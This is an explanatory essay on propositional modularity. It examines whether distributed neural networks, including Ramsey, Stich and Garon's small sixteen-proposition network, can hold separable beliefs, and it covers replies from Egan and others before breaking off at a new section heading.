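# Propositional modularity: can a distributed network hold separate beliefs or belief fragments?

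## Beliefs, fragments and distributed networks: the background

Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This is easy to imagine, because common sense treats a belief as something a person can gain or lose on its own. Suppose Henry's memory is a network of simple connected units, and every connection helps to store every fact he knows. It is unclear whether such a network could lose the fact about the keys and keep the rest, or even whether it would contain anything we could identify as the belief about the keys.

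The example of Henry comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), which argues that if human memory is a network of roughly this kind, then there are no beliefs of the sort common sense describes. Propositional modularity is the paper's name for the common-sense assumption that a mind holds its propositions as separate working parts. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. To see what would count for or against this assumption, we need some terms from the philosophy of belief and from network engineering.

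### Standing and occurrent belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. The word does not imply faith or doubt, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that the mug is on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. When the thought comes to mind, his belief is occurrent, meaning that he is using it at that moment. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, he still has it as a standing belief.

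At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs, held but not currently in use. Ramsey and colleagues ask whether kangaroos are marsupials. Most readers have believed so for years, but probably had no use for the belief today until the question came up. On a common view, a standing belief is a representation in long-term memory, and it becomes occurrent when something brings it into working memory. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe the distinction this way in *Belief*, adding that some standing beliefs are easier to access than others and that different prompts bring them up differently.

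Some beliefs are probably not stored separately. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but memory is unlikely to hold an entry for each. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit or implicit, meaning that the person can quickly derive them from something stored in memory. A person who forgot how many planets there are would lose the whole series at once. This would not be evidence that the beliefs are inseparable, because only one of them was stored.

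### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number, and each connection has a strength, or weight, which is another. In Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the rule for passing influence along is a single multiplication: the activation of the sending unit times the weight of the connection. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit sums these influences, adds a bias (a fixed number of its own that makes it more or less ready to become active), and puts the total through a simple function, often one that squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is

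a_j = f( Σ_i w_ij · a_i + b_j ),

where a_i is the activation of sending unit *i*, w_ij the weight from *i* to *j*, and b_j the bias. Take two senders with activations 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.2. The total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the usual squeezing function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns that into about 0.67.

Input units receive their activations from outside the network, and these encode an input such as a picture or a sentence. The activations of the output units encode the network's answer. The designer assigns no meanings to the hidden units between them, and what each hidden unit responds to depends on the weights that training produces.

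Networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains with a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The weights start at random values. The trainer presents a photograph, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and works backwards from the error to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it. The trainer then adjusts every weight slightly and goes on to the next photograph. A small network may need hundreds of thousands of these rounds.

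This procedure explains why anyone would worry about Henry. Each example slightly changes a great many weights, and the next example changes many of the same ones, so the final weights are a compromise among all the examples. No step stores a particular fact in a particular place. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English, shows the usual result. It learned to treat vowels and consonants differently, but it had no separate unit for either. Analysis found that each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units.

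After training, a network's weights and biases stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. Researchers therefore usually take the weights to encode what the network knows, which makes the weights and biases the natural place to look for standing beliefs. Activations look more like occurrent beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues point out that activations cannot be standing beliefs, because a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, whereas a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once, most of them idle.

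### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models use a later network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Backpropagation still sets the weights. In the first and longest phase of training, the "correct answer" is the token that came next in an existing text.

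Inside the model, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so a late layer works on the sum of what all the earlier layers contributed.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at "of" can take information from the stream at "Tower" and add some of it to the stream at "of". The MLP block works on one position at a time and is a small network of the older kind. It takes in numbers from the stream, passes them through a row of hidden units, and puts the output back into the stream.

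Heads and MLP blocks consist of weights, while the residual stream and the values of the hidden units are activations. So if a user types a new fact into a conversation, the model can use it while the text is still in its input, but the weights do not change.

### Distributed storage and superposition

"Distributed" has more than one meaning, and the argument about belief depends on which one is meant. The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished these meanings in a 1991 survey, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes. In the weaker sense, a representation is distributed if it is extended, meaning that it uses many units to represent one item. Extension is useful because losing one unit out of many does little damage. But extended representations can still be completely separate, just as two murals side by side can each cover forty tiles without sharing any.

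Van Gelder thought the important idea was superposition, which is stronger. Two items are superposed when the same resources represent both, much as one piece of film can hold two photographs. In a network, the shared resource can be a set of units, where each item is a different pattern of activity, or a set of weights that together encode many associations. For standing beliefs, the relevant resource is the weights. From here on, distributed storage means that each item is spread over many weights, and superposition means that many items share the same weights or activations, each of which carries part of many items.

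A system can have distributed representations without superposition. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a note in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a code with one neuron for "green", another for "square", and so on. Representing a green square takes several neurons, so the representation is distributed in a sense, but each neuron has one clear meaning and nothing is superposed. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Andy Clark, a philosopher friendly to connectionism, similarly conceded that traditional symbolic models can also break a representation into small features, and that superposition sets distributed networks apart.

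Superposition comes in degrees, and finding out whether a given network uses it takes investigation. LibreTexts reports an experiment by David Medler, Michael Dawson and Alan Kingstone, who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and then disabled the units one at a time. Disabling units with more local roles caused more severe and specific deficits. So some units in an ordinary trained network had fairly specialized roles, though nobody had designed them that way.

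Items that share parts of a memory can still be separable. In a traditional semantic network, where labelled links join concepts, the node for "fur" may serve both "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur". This is a mild form of superposition, but one can still delete the link between cats and fur without changing what is stored about dogs. Sharing threatens Henry's kind of forgetting when it is so thorough that no part or aspect of the system both corresponds to one item and can change or act without the others.

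### Propositional modularity and three tests

Propositional modularity is the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. A belief is functionally discrete if it is separate in what it does, even if it is not separate in space. It could be spread all over the brain and still appear, disappear and act as a unit. Beliefs have meaning in the sense that each is a belief *that* something is so, and they have their effects because of this content. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and who learn that there is snow there, typically conclude that the train will be late. Ramsey and colleagues took the term from Stich's 1983 book and extended the thesis to desires and other attitudes towards propositions.

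They also warned against confusing it with the "modularity of mind" that Jerry Fodor defended in the same year. Fodor's modules are whole faculties, such as vision or the parsing of speech, that run largely independently of what the person believes. For example, a visual illusion still looks the same to someone who knows it is an illusion. A mind could have such modules but no separable beliefs, or the reverse.

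The examples in the 1990 paper yield three tests. Their names are new here and do not appear in the paper.

The single-change test is whether a system can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, as in Henry's case. Nobody could acquire the belief about the keys without already knowing something about keys and refrigerators, and a new belief often leads to others, as when Henry hears where the keys are and concludes that they are not in his jacket. Common sense allows for both, and holds only that the one change *can* happen alone once the background is in place. Even this claim is not trivially true. Some philosophers think that people represent the world in something like maps, and moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis. A memory of that kind would have trouble with single changes for reasons unrelated to neural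 networks.

The selective-activity test checks whether one stored belief can be causally active on an occasion while another, equally relevant belief is inert. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is normally a fact about which belief he actually reasoned from, or whether he used both, though it may be hard to establish from outside. If he had lacked the belief he used, he might have reached the same conclusion from the other one, so an investigator who removes a belief and sees no change in the answer has not shown that the belief was idle.

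Under the common-kind test, different systems that believe the same thing must share a feature that supports lawlike generalizations. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it supports such generalizations. "Is made of copper" is projectable because what we learn about the conductivity of a few copper objects carries over to the rest, whereas "is in the kitchen drawer" is not, since examining a few objects in the drawer tells us almost nothing about the next one. Common sense and traditional psychology both treat "believes that the policeman arrested the hippie" as projectable. Psychologists expect to find regularities in how people acquire and forget this belief, even though those people may differ in every other way.

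A list of sentences in the head would easily pass all the tests. One can delete a single line, or consult one line and ignore another, and two lists with the same entry have that entry in common. But a system can pass some of the tests and fail others. Two people might each have beliefs that they can lose one at a time and use selectively, but in codes so different that the beliefs share no common feature. Their beliefs would then fail only the common-kind test.

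### Fragments

A fragment is a body of information that a person uses together under some cues but not under others. It may conflict with the person's other beliefs. A fragment is a body of beliefs rather than a single belief, although in the limiting case it might have only one member. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe theories of fragmented belief as putting a person's beliefs into distinct stores, perhaps with copies of the same belief in several of them. They describe the rival picture as a single web in which a change to any belief can alter the whole.

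Ramsey and colleagues note that, according to common sense, Henry could have believed for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored in fragments might say that this belief belongs to a body of information that Henry uses in the kitchen but not in the bedroom. This explanation requires that body of information to be separable from others, but it does not require the beliefs within it to be separable from one another. A network could therefore fail the single-change test for each belief and still contain fragments.

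## The 1990 argument and its sixteen-proposition network

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues argued only that there are no beliefs if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, and they thought it too early to tell whether it does. Readers who trust such networks as models of memory can conclude that nobody believes anything, but those who find that absurd can conclude instead that human memory doesn't work that way. Ramsey and colleagues expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

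In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Common-sense psychology is a theory that people use to explain and predict behaviour, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
2. This theory is committed to propositional modularity, so it treats beliefs as separate working parts of a mind.
3. In some networks, no state or part stands for a single proposition and acts on some occasions but not on others.
4. So if such a network is the correct account of human memory, human memory contains nothing that comes close to the common-sense description of a belief.
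5. If a better theory replaces an old one and contains nothing with which we could plausibly identify the old theory's posits, those posits do not exist.
6. So if such a network is the correct account of human memory, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon take the first step from earlier philosophers and spend little time on it. They support the second with examples of everyday explanation, the third with a small network they trained, and the fifth with cases from the history of science.

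### What the examples require

Henry and his keys illustrate the single-change test, and Alice illustrates the selective-activity test. Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it there, and she also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would have been enough to make her go. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether she went for one reason, the other, or both. She might have gone only to see the assistant, even though she would have gone to send the e-mail if she had not wanted to see him.

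Clouseau's two routes to the conclusion that the butler is lying have the same structure, with an inference in place of an action.

In 1991 Andy Clark proposed settling such questions by asking what would have happened without the belief. He meant this as a way to attribute effects to single beliefs even in a thoroughly superposed network. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, so only the first belief caused the call. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the method gives the wrong result for Clouseau. If Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train, but would otherwise have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel, the method implies that the train belief had no effect,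 even though it led him to the conclusion. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion.

The 1990 paper bases the common-kind test on everyday generalizations about believers, rather than on a fictional character. One such generalization is that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

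### The networks that the argument is about

Most models of memory before connectionism raised no difficulty for propositional modularity. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with a semantic network in the style of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's 1972 model. Each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting that node and its links removes the proposition and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A question sends activation spreading through the network. If the search ends before it reaches the node for "cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the answer.

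The argument concerns networks that differ from this in three ways. First, they store information in a widely distributed way. Second, they are subsymbolic, Smolensky's term for networks in which no hidden unit or small group of units can naturally be read as a symbol for some feature of the world. Third, their builders offer them as cognitive models, or accounts of how memory works at the level where psychologists theorize.

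Under the third condition, the 1990 argument applies only if the network is a rival to the semantic network, so that at most one of them can be right. Someone might instead hold that the network only describes how the brain runs a memory of separate sentences. The two would then be compatible, as a description of a computer's circuits is compatible with a description of its program, and the network would give no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

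The first condition requires more than distributed storage. Ramsey, Stich and Garon use "widely distributed" to mean that the representation of a particular proposition cannot be isolated anywhere in the units, weights and biases. On this definition, the third step of the argument is close to true by definition, because it says that networks without isolable propositions have no isolable propositions. The substantial question is whether any trained network is of this kind, and they offer one as an example.

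### Network A

They trained a network called Network A to classify sixteen short sentences about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, with 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units and 4 from the hidden units to the output. Each of the five hidden and output units also has a bias, so 73 numbers were set in training.

The first eight inputs encode the subject and the last eight the attribute. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111, so the input for "Dogs have fur" is 1100001100001111. Backpropagation ran until the output was above .9 for every true sentence and below .1 for every false one. The table shows the training set and how many attribute inputs each attribute turns on. A dash marks a combination that the training set left out.

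| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |
| Attribute inputs on | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A network without hidden units could not have learned this set. The paper does not give the proof, but it is short. Without hidden units, the output depends only on a sum: a score for the subject plus a score for the attribute. The sentence comes out true if the sum is above some threshold *t* and false if it is below. Four of the sixteen sentences then require

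dogs + fleas > t (true)

fish + fins > t (true)

fish + fleas < t (false)

dogs + fins < t (false)

Adding the first two lines gives dogs + fleas + fish + fins > 2t. Adding the last two gives dogs + fleas + fish + fins < 2t. No scores can satisfy both inequalities, however long the network is trained.

So the hidden units have to combine subject and attribute, and no single connection from an input can store the proposition that dogs have fleas. This rules out the simplest form of separate storage, a link between "dogs" and "fleas" that one could cut. The network also cannot reserve one hidden unit for each true sentence, because there are ten true sentences and only four hidden units. These facts don't rule out less obvious forms of separate storage.

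The authors draw a stronger conclusion from Network A. Whenever the network answers a question, many weights, biases and hidden units take part in the computation, and each also helps encode other propositions. In a semantic network, one can ask whether the node for a certain proposition was active in a search. The authors write that it "simply makes no sense to ask" the corresponding question about Network A.

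Network A also correctly answered "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. As the authors argue, this rebuts the charge that such networks can only repeat what they were taught. But the codes in the table allow a shortcut, which weakens the example as a model of sixteen beliefs. A sentence about dogs or cats is true if its attribute turns on four or more inputs, and a sentence about fish is true if its attribute turns on fewer than four. This rule gives the right answer for all sixteen training sentences and both new ones. Two hidden units could apply it, one switching on for a dog or cat with four or more attribute inputs and the other for a fish with fewer.

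Correct answers alone cannot show whether the network learned this rule; that depends on its weights. If it did, its sixteen answers are like the tacit belief that there are fewer than nine planets. Deleting "Cats have fur" would probably also affect "Cats have paws", because the network would never have stored them as two items. It would then fail the single-change test for a reason that has little to do with superposition. A fairer test would use facts that no rule connects, such as where Henry's keys are.

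### The seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this proposition would add only a single node and its links, and anyone could identify them and check whether they played a part in answering some question. The differences between Networks A and B, by contrast, are many and widespread, and according to Ramsey and colleagues they do not correspond to anything we could call the added belief.

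Widespread differences between the weights of Networks A and B do not show that adding the seventeenth proposition required widespread changes. Training begins from random weights, and two networks trained on the same list from different starting points will usually end up with different weights throughout. To show that the proposition required widespread changes, one would have to start with the trained Network A and find the smallest change that adds it.

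The published codes make such a change easy to find. The code for "eggs", 11001000, turns on the first two attribute inputs, which are off in all sixteen of the other sentences. An input that is off passes nothing on, so the eight weights from these two inputs to the hidden units have no effect on the sixteen answers. One could therefore teach Network A "Fish have eggs" by changing only these eight weights and keeping its other 65 weights and biases fixed, without affecting what it had already learned.

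Suitable values for the eight weights must exist, because large enough weights can push each hidden unit almost fully on or off, as we choose. We turn on the hidden units that raise the output and turn off those that lower it. The output will then be at least as high as for any sentence the network already classifies as true, so it will be above .9.

For this one proposition, then, Network A passes the single-change test, at least for the original sixteen. But weights large enough to outweigh the rest of the input would also make the network answer "true" to "Dogs have eggs". The change also depends on how the propositions happen to be coded, and it would not work for "Dogs have fur", because other sentences use every one of its inputs. Still, the authors describe each weight in Network B as carrying information about many propositions, and that description does not fit these eight weights,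 which bear on only one of the seventeen.

Ramsey and colleagues draw a second lesson from the two networks, suggested by Fodor, about the common-kind test. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur. Adding or removing a few training sentences could produce any number of further networks that also store it, each as different from A and B as they are from each other. Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory could describe. In common-sense psychology, everyone who believes that dogs have fur belongs to one psychological kind, but they say that for the connectionist the corresponding networks are "a chaotically disjunctive set", a list of cases joined by "or" with nothing to unite them.

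This claim goes well beyond the evidence. The networks differ weight by weight, but they could share a relation among many weights, or a pattern in the hidden activations that appears only after the right transformation. Two maps of the same city, drawn at different scales and orientations, also differ at nearly every point on the page. The paper compares two networks and reports no search for such features.

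Stich made the point about widespread change in 1988, before there was a trained network to illustrate it. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, he asks us to imagine someone who used to think that the hippie touched the debutante and now thinks that he did not. A symbolic model can record the change by attaching "not" to a stored sentence. When a trainer gets a network to change its answer from yes to no, weights shift throughout the network, and generally no stable cluster of elements stands for the proposition both before and after. Stich directed this argument at the symbols that psychologists posit in their models, and left everyday belief for another occasion.

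### Objections and replies

The 1990 paper answers several objections. The first is that Networks A and B are not serious models of human memory. Daniel Dennett and others doubted that a network that learns fifteen or twenty propositions could be scaled up to many thousands. Other critics thought that such networks could not generalize. A third complaint was that people pick up facts one at a time. If we tell Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, he remembers it without anything like the retraining that Network A would need.

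The authors answer the complaint about generalization with the sentences about cats. They reply that they do not need to answer the other complaints, because they defend only a conditional. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so they "win by default" if human memory turns out not to be a network of this kind.

This is logically correct but establishes little. "If human memory is a filing cabinet, there are no beliefs" is also true, simply because its antecedent is false. The conditional is interesting only if its antecedent has some chance of being true and would count against belief. The complaint about Henry matters here because, if people do learn and forget single facts, a network that cannot do so is a poor model of people, and its failure on the single-change test is evidence only about the network, not about belief.

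Critics who raise the second group of objections accept that the networks are worth taking seriously but hold that they store propositions separately after all. In the first version, (iia), the separate storage exists but is hard to see. For example, a computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who inspected those addresses would have trouble locating the sentence. Yet someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. The critics suggest that Network A may store its propositions in a similar way.

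Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to showing that a covert, functionally discrete encoding is impossible, and that if someone discovered such an encoding, their own argument "would be seriously undermined". But they put the burden of proof on the critic, who has to show that such an encoding is likely and not merely possible.

Once the authors concede that a covert encoding might exist, it does make sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer, and the question might have an answer that nobody has found. The authors can claim only that one method, looking at the weights, revealed no separate beliefs. The third step of the argument thus becomes an empirical hypothesis that must be tested again for each network and each new method of analysis.

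Their view of the burden of proof was reasonable in 1990, when there was little reason to expect hidden order in trained weights. It also gave critics a definite task, which some took up within a few years by reanalysing small networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes that Forster and Saidel did this in 1994.

The next version, (iib), proposes that each belief is a pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently on a scale of 100. These values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, where each proposition has its own point, and the belief that dogs have fur would be that point. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that a standing belief persists while it is idle, whereas the network is at this point only while it processes that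 sentence. This objection seems decisive against identifying activation patterns with standing beliefs, but it leaves open whether such a pattern could be an occurrent belief.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like the repair in (iic). A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is dry. Similarly, Network A is always disposed to move to a certain point if someone presents "Dogs have fur". The standing belief could be this disposition, and the occurrent belief could be the resulting activation pattern.

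Ramsey, Stich and Garon accept that dispositions last long enough, but they deny that dispositions are separate causes. Suppose a network is disposed to react in one way to the sentence about the train and in another to the sentence about the hotel. Both dispositions rest on the same weights, and the authors see no way to say that the first caused the network's answer to a question about the butler on one occasion and the second did on another. The proposal also doesn't seem to distinguish a Clouseau who has just inferred that the butler did it from one who inferred it some time ago and is now reporting a long-standing belief.

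The reply depends on the selective-activity test. Dispositions do better on the single-change test. If one network outputs "false" for "Fish have eggs", another outputs "true", and they agree on everything else, then they differ by exactly one disposition of the relevant sort, however many weights differ. Network A is also poorly suited to testing selective activity, because it takes in one sentence and outputs one verdict. It never combines two stored premises to reach a conclusion, so nothing it does corresponds to Clouseau's choice between the hotel and the train. To find out whether distributed storage rules out selective activity, we would need a network that can reach the same answer by two routes.

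Ramsey later thought the 1990 argument had not gone far enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2007 that networks of this kind contain no inner representations, let alone any that resemble beliefs.

### Eliminating a posit and revising it

If human memory turns out to be a network with nothing in it that fits the common-sense description of belief, we could conclude either that there are no beliefs or that there are beliefs and common sense was wrong about what they are like. The fifth step of the argument is meant to decide between these conclusions.

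Both outcomes have precedents. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about what planets are and how they move. Copernicus and Galileo gave a better account of the same objects, and nobody thinks they showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. Chemists before Lavoisier explained burning by phlogiston, a substance supposedly released from things as they burned. When Lavoisier's theory replaced theirs, chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist.

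Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory ontologically conservative if the new theory keeps the old theory's entities or reduces them to its own, as physicists reduced temperature to the average energy of moving molecules. They call the change ontologically radical if the new theory does neither. Eliminativism about belief requires a radical change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the terms come from a 1974 article by Steven Savitt.

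Ramsey, Stich and Garon know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of theory change apart. They suggest looking at the posits of both theories and asking whether they are "deeply and fundamentally different", and they admit that this is a judgment call. They compare their case to that of caloric, the elastic fluid that physicists once took heat to be. Moving molecules are nothing like a fluid that flows from hot bodies into cold ones. In their judgment, the weights of Network A are also nothing like a store of separate beliefs.

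William Lycan, whom the 1990 paper quotes, was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still say that we had been talking about belief all along. On his view, the word "belief" points dimly at some natural kind that a mature psychology will describe. The paper answers that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that earlier chemists were wrong about a lot of things. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that a theory can fail to vindicate our everyday categories without refuting them, as quantum physics does with tables and chairs.

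In 1991 Stich withdrew the answer to Lycan. He now thought that whether "belief" refers to anything depends on a theory of reference, an account of how words attach to things, and that no such theory settles these cases. If a word refers only to what fits nearly everything the old theory said, then small mistakes in a theory mean that the things it describes don't exist. Since every current theory probably contains some mistakes, nothing we now believe in would exist. If a word can refer to something its users were almost entirely wrong about, it is hard to see how anything could ever count as eliminated. Stich suggests imagining that the claims of a theory you accept turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people stop having clear intuitions once the theory has gone seriously wrong. He concluded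 that if common-sense psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

Stich's change of mind affects only the last part of the argument, not the claim about networks. Whether a particular memory holds separate, selectively active beliefs depends on how it works, and we can study that without deciding what to call the result.

A third possible outcome is that a category turns out to be useless to science although its members are real. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, calls this category dissolution and insists that it is not eliminativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds. The category is not useful in botany, because what counts as a weed depends on what a gardener wants, but nobody concludes that the plants don't exist.

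The distinction matters for the common-kind test. Suppose each person's memory holds separate beliefs that can be gained or lost one at a time and that act selectively, but no two people encode the same belief in the same way. Psychologists might then find no lawlike generalization about everyone who believes that dogs have fur. Each believer would still have a state that represents the proposition and does what a belief is supposed to do, so failing this test alone would not make beliefs any less real than weeds are.

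## Does everyday talk of belief require separate inner states?

If everyday talk of belief implied nothing about how memory works internally, no discovery about memory could show that there are no beliefs. Several philosophers answered the 1990 argument in roughly this way. They accepted its description of networks like Network A but disputed its account of common sense or the inference drawn from that account.

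The example of Inspector Clouseau is a useful check on these replies. He could infer that the butler is lying either from his belief about the hotel or from his belief about the train. Philosophers who say that he could reason from one belief while the other stayed idle keep the selective-activity test, so any network that models him must contain some difference between his using one belief and his using the other. If philosophers instead say that there need be no fact about which belief he used, they drop the test and also give up something that people ordinarily say about one another's reasons.

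### Causes without separate parts

Frances Egan accepts more of the argument than most of its critics. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), she grants that common-sense psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, and that many networks have no separate part for each proposition. She denies that the two conflict. She reconstructs the argument as follows:

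1. The network has no functionally discrete, identifiable parts that we can interpret as representing individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Common-sense psychology implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human cognition are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

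Her first objection is that (2) does not follow from (1). It would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for this. To establish (2), they would have to show that distributed representations are epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the network but do not affect what it does. Researchers who work with distributed representations do not treat them as epiphenomenal.

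This is a good objection to (2) as Egan words it, but Ramsey and colleagues' complaint about Network A was slightly different. They thought it made no sense to ask *which* proposition helped produce a given answer. If every stored belief affected every answer, a network would have no epiphenomenal beliefs, but it still could not model a Clouseau who reasons only from his belief about the train.

Egan suggests that we might explain standing beliefs by the network's learning history and connection strengths, and occurrent beliefs by the current activations of its hidden units. Two Clouseaus with the same weights could then differ in their activations, and this might be the missing difference between the one who reasons from the train and the one who reasons from the hotel. Some may want a single account of both kinds of belief, but Egan replies that Jerry Fodor's rival theory doesn't give one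 either. Fodor holds that thinking operates on sentences in an inner code, but memory has no room for a sentence for every standing belief. So he holds that only beliefs that take part in a mental process are stored as sentences, and treats the rest as dispositions. Egan says that, as of 1995, nobody had explained how such a disposition comes to take part in an inference.

In her second objection, she grants (2) for the sake of argument. Even if the causal laws of network theory never mention the complicated states that represent single propositions, beliefs could still be causes, because a higher-level science often identifies causes that look arbitrary in the terms of a lower-level science. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they treat it as a discrete item with its own role in development. The gene still counts as a cause even though the chemical structure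 that realizes it probably has no special place in the laws of biochemistry, and may have no discrete biochemical role. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, had similarly argued that the states of folk psychology need not correspond neatly to those of a lower-level theory.

The gene is an awkward example because it has the kind of compact, identifiable basis that beliefs in Network A seem to lack. Egan wrote that it had no biochemical characterization yet, but biologists had known for years that it differs from the normal gene for one of haemoglobin's chains by a single DNA base.

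Waves are a better example. When two waves cross on a pond, the same water carries both. Either wave could have been there without the other, and one may rock a toy boat before the other reaches it. So two things can be discrete at one level even though they share all their material at the level below. But we can say which wave rocked the boat only because the motion of the water determines which one did. If Clouseau can reason from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel, something in the state of his memory should determine that too, even if it is not a separate part. Egan's objections make the selective-activity test easier to pass, but they do not eliminate it.

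### Egan's minimalism

The 1990 argument would recover if people were committed, quite apart from propositional modularity, to beliefs having discrete parts underneath. Egan argues that they are not. On her view, which she calls minimalism, folk psychology says that beliefs and desires are inner states with meaning, and it characterizes them by their typical causes and effects. The theory consists of generalizations such as these:

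- If someone wants something, and believes that doing A is the only way to bring it about, then other things being equal she will do A.
- If someone believes *p*, and comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, then other things being equal she will come to believe *q*.

Neither generalization refers to sentences in the head, activation patterns or brain tissue. Egan draws partly on developmental psychology to argue that people have no further commitments. By the age of six or seven, children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention and can explain what others do, but nothing suggests that they have views about how inner causes are realized. Adults agree closely about who believes what, even though they disagree about what beliefs are made of or have no idea.

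This shows that people lack a theory of how beliefs work internally, but an explanation can depend on facts that the person giving it has never considered. A six-year-old who says that the dog, not the cat, knocked over the vase has no theory of momentum, but she is still wrong if the dog was nowhere near the vase. In the same way, someone who says that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, not his belief about the hotel, may know nothing about memory, but her claim is true only if the two beliefs played different parts in his reasoning.

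Egan thinks that only fantastic discoveries would clearly falsify folk psychology. Her example is a population of robots that look and act like people while Martian scientists work their limbs and mouths by remote control. The robots' behaviour does not come from beliefs of their own, so they fail what she calls the autonomy condition. She finds the same condition in the law, since a court would not convict someone of murder for killing under a hypnotist's control.

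There seems to be no reason to end the list of falsifying discoveries there. Suppose that when people have two sufficient reasons, nothing in them ever distinguishes acting on one from acting on the other. A large class of everyday explanations would then be false, even with no Martians involved. Egan's own generalizations wouldn't reveal this, because they concern what a person will do given her beliefs, and Clouseau draws the same conclusion by either route.

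Minimalism does better against a stronger demand, from Martin Davies's *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). Someone who knows what a bachelor is can infer that Oscar is unmarried from his being a bachelor, and can do the same for Elmer. Davies holds that in our ordinary conception of a thinker, both inferences come from one capacity, mastery of the concept, and that this requires a common inner mechanism. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. In Smolensky's example, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but share no identical part that stands for coffee. Egan replies that people may well attribute one capacity without supposing that one mechanism underlies it. This seems right, because even if Clouseau's thoughts about trains involved slightly different patterns on different days, there could still be a fact about whether he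 reasoned from his belief about the train today.

### Bogdan on architectural nonchalance

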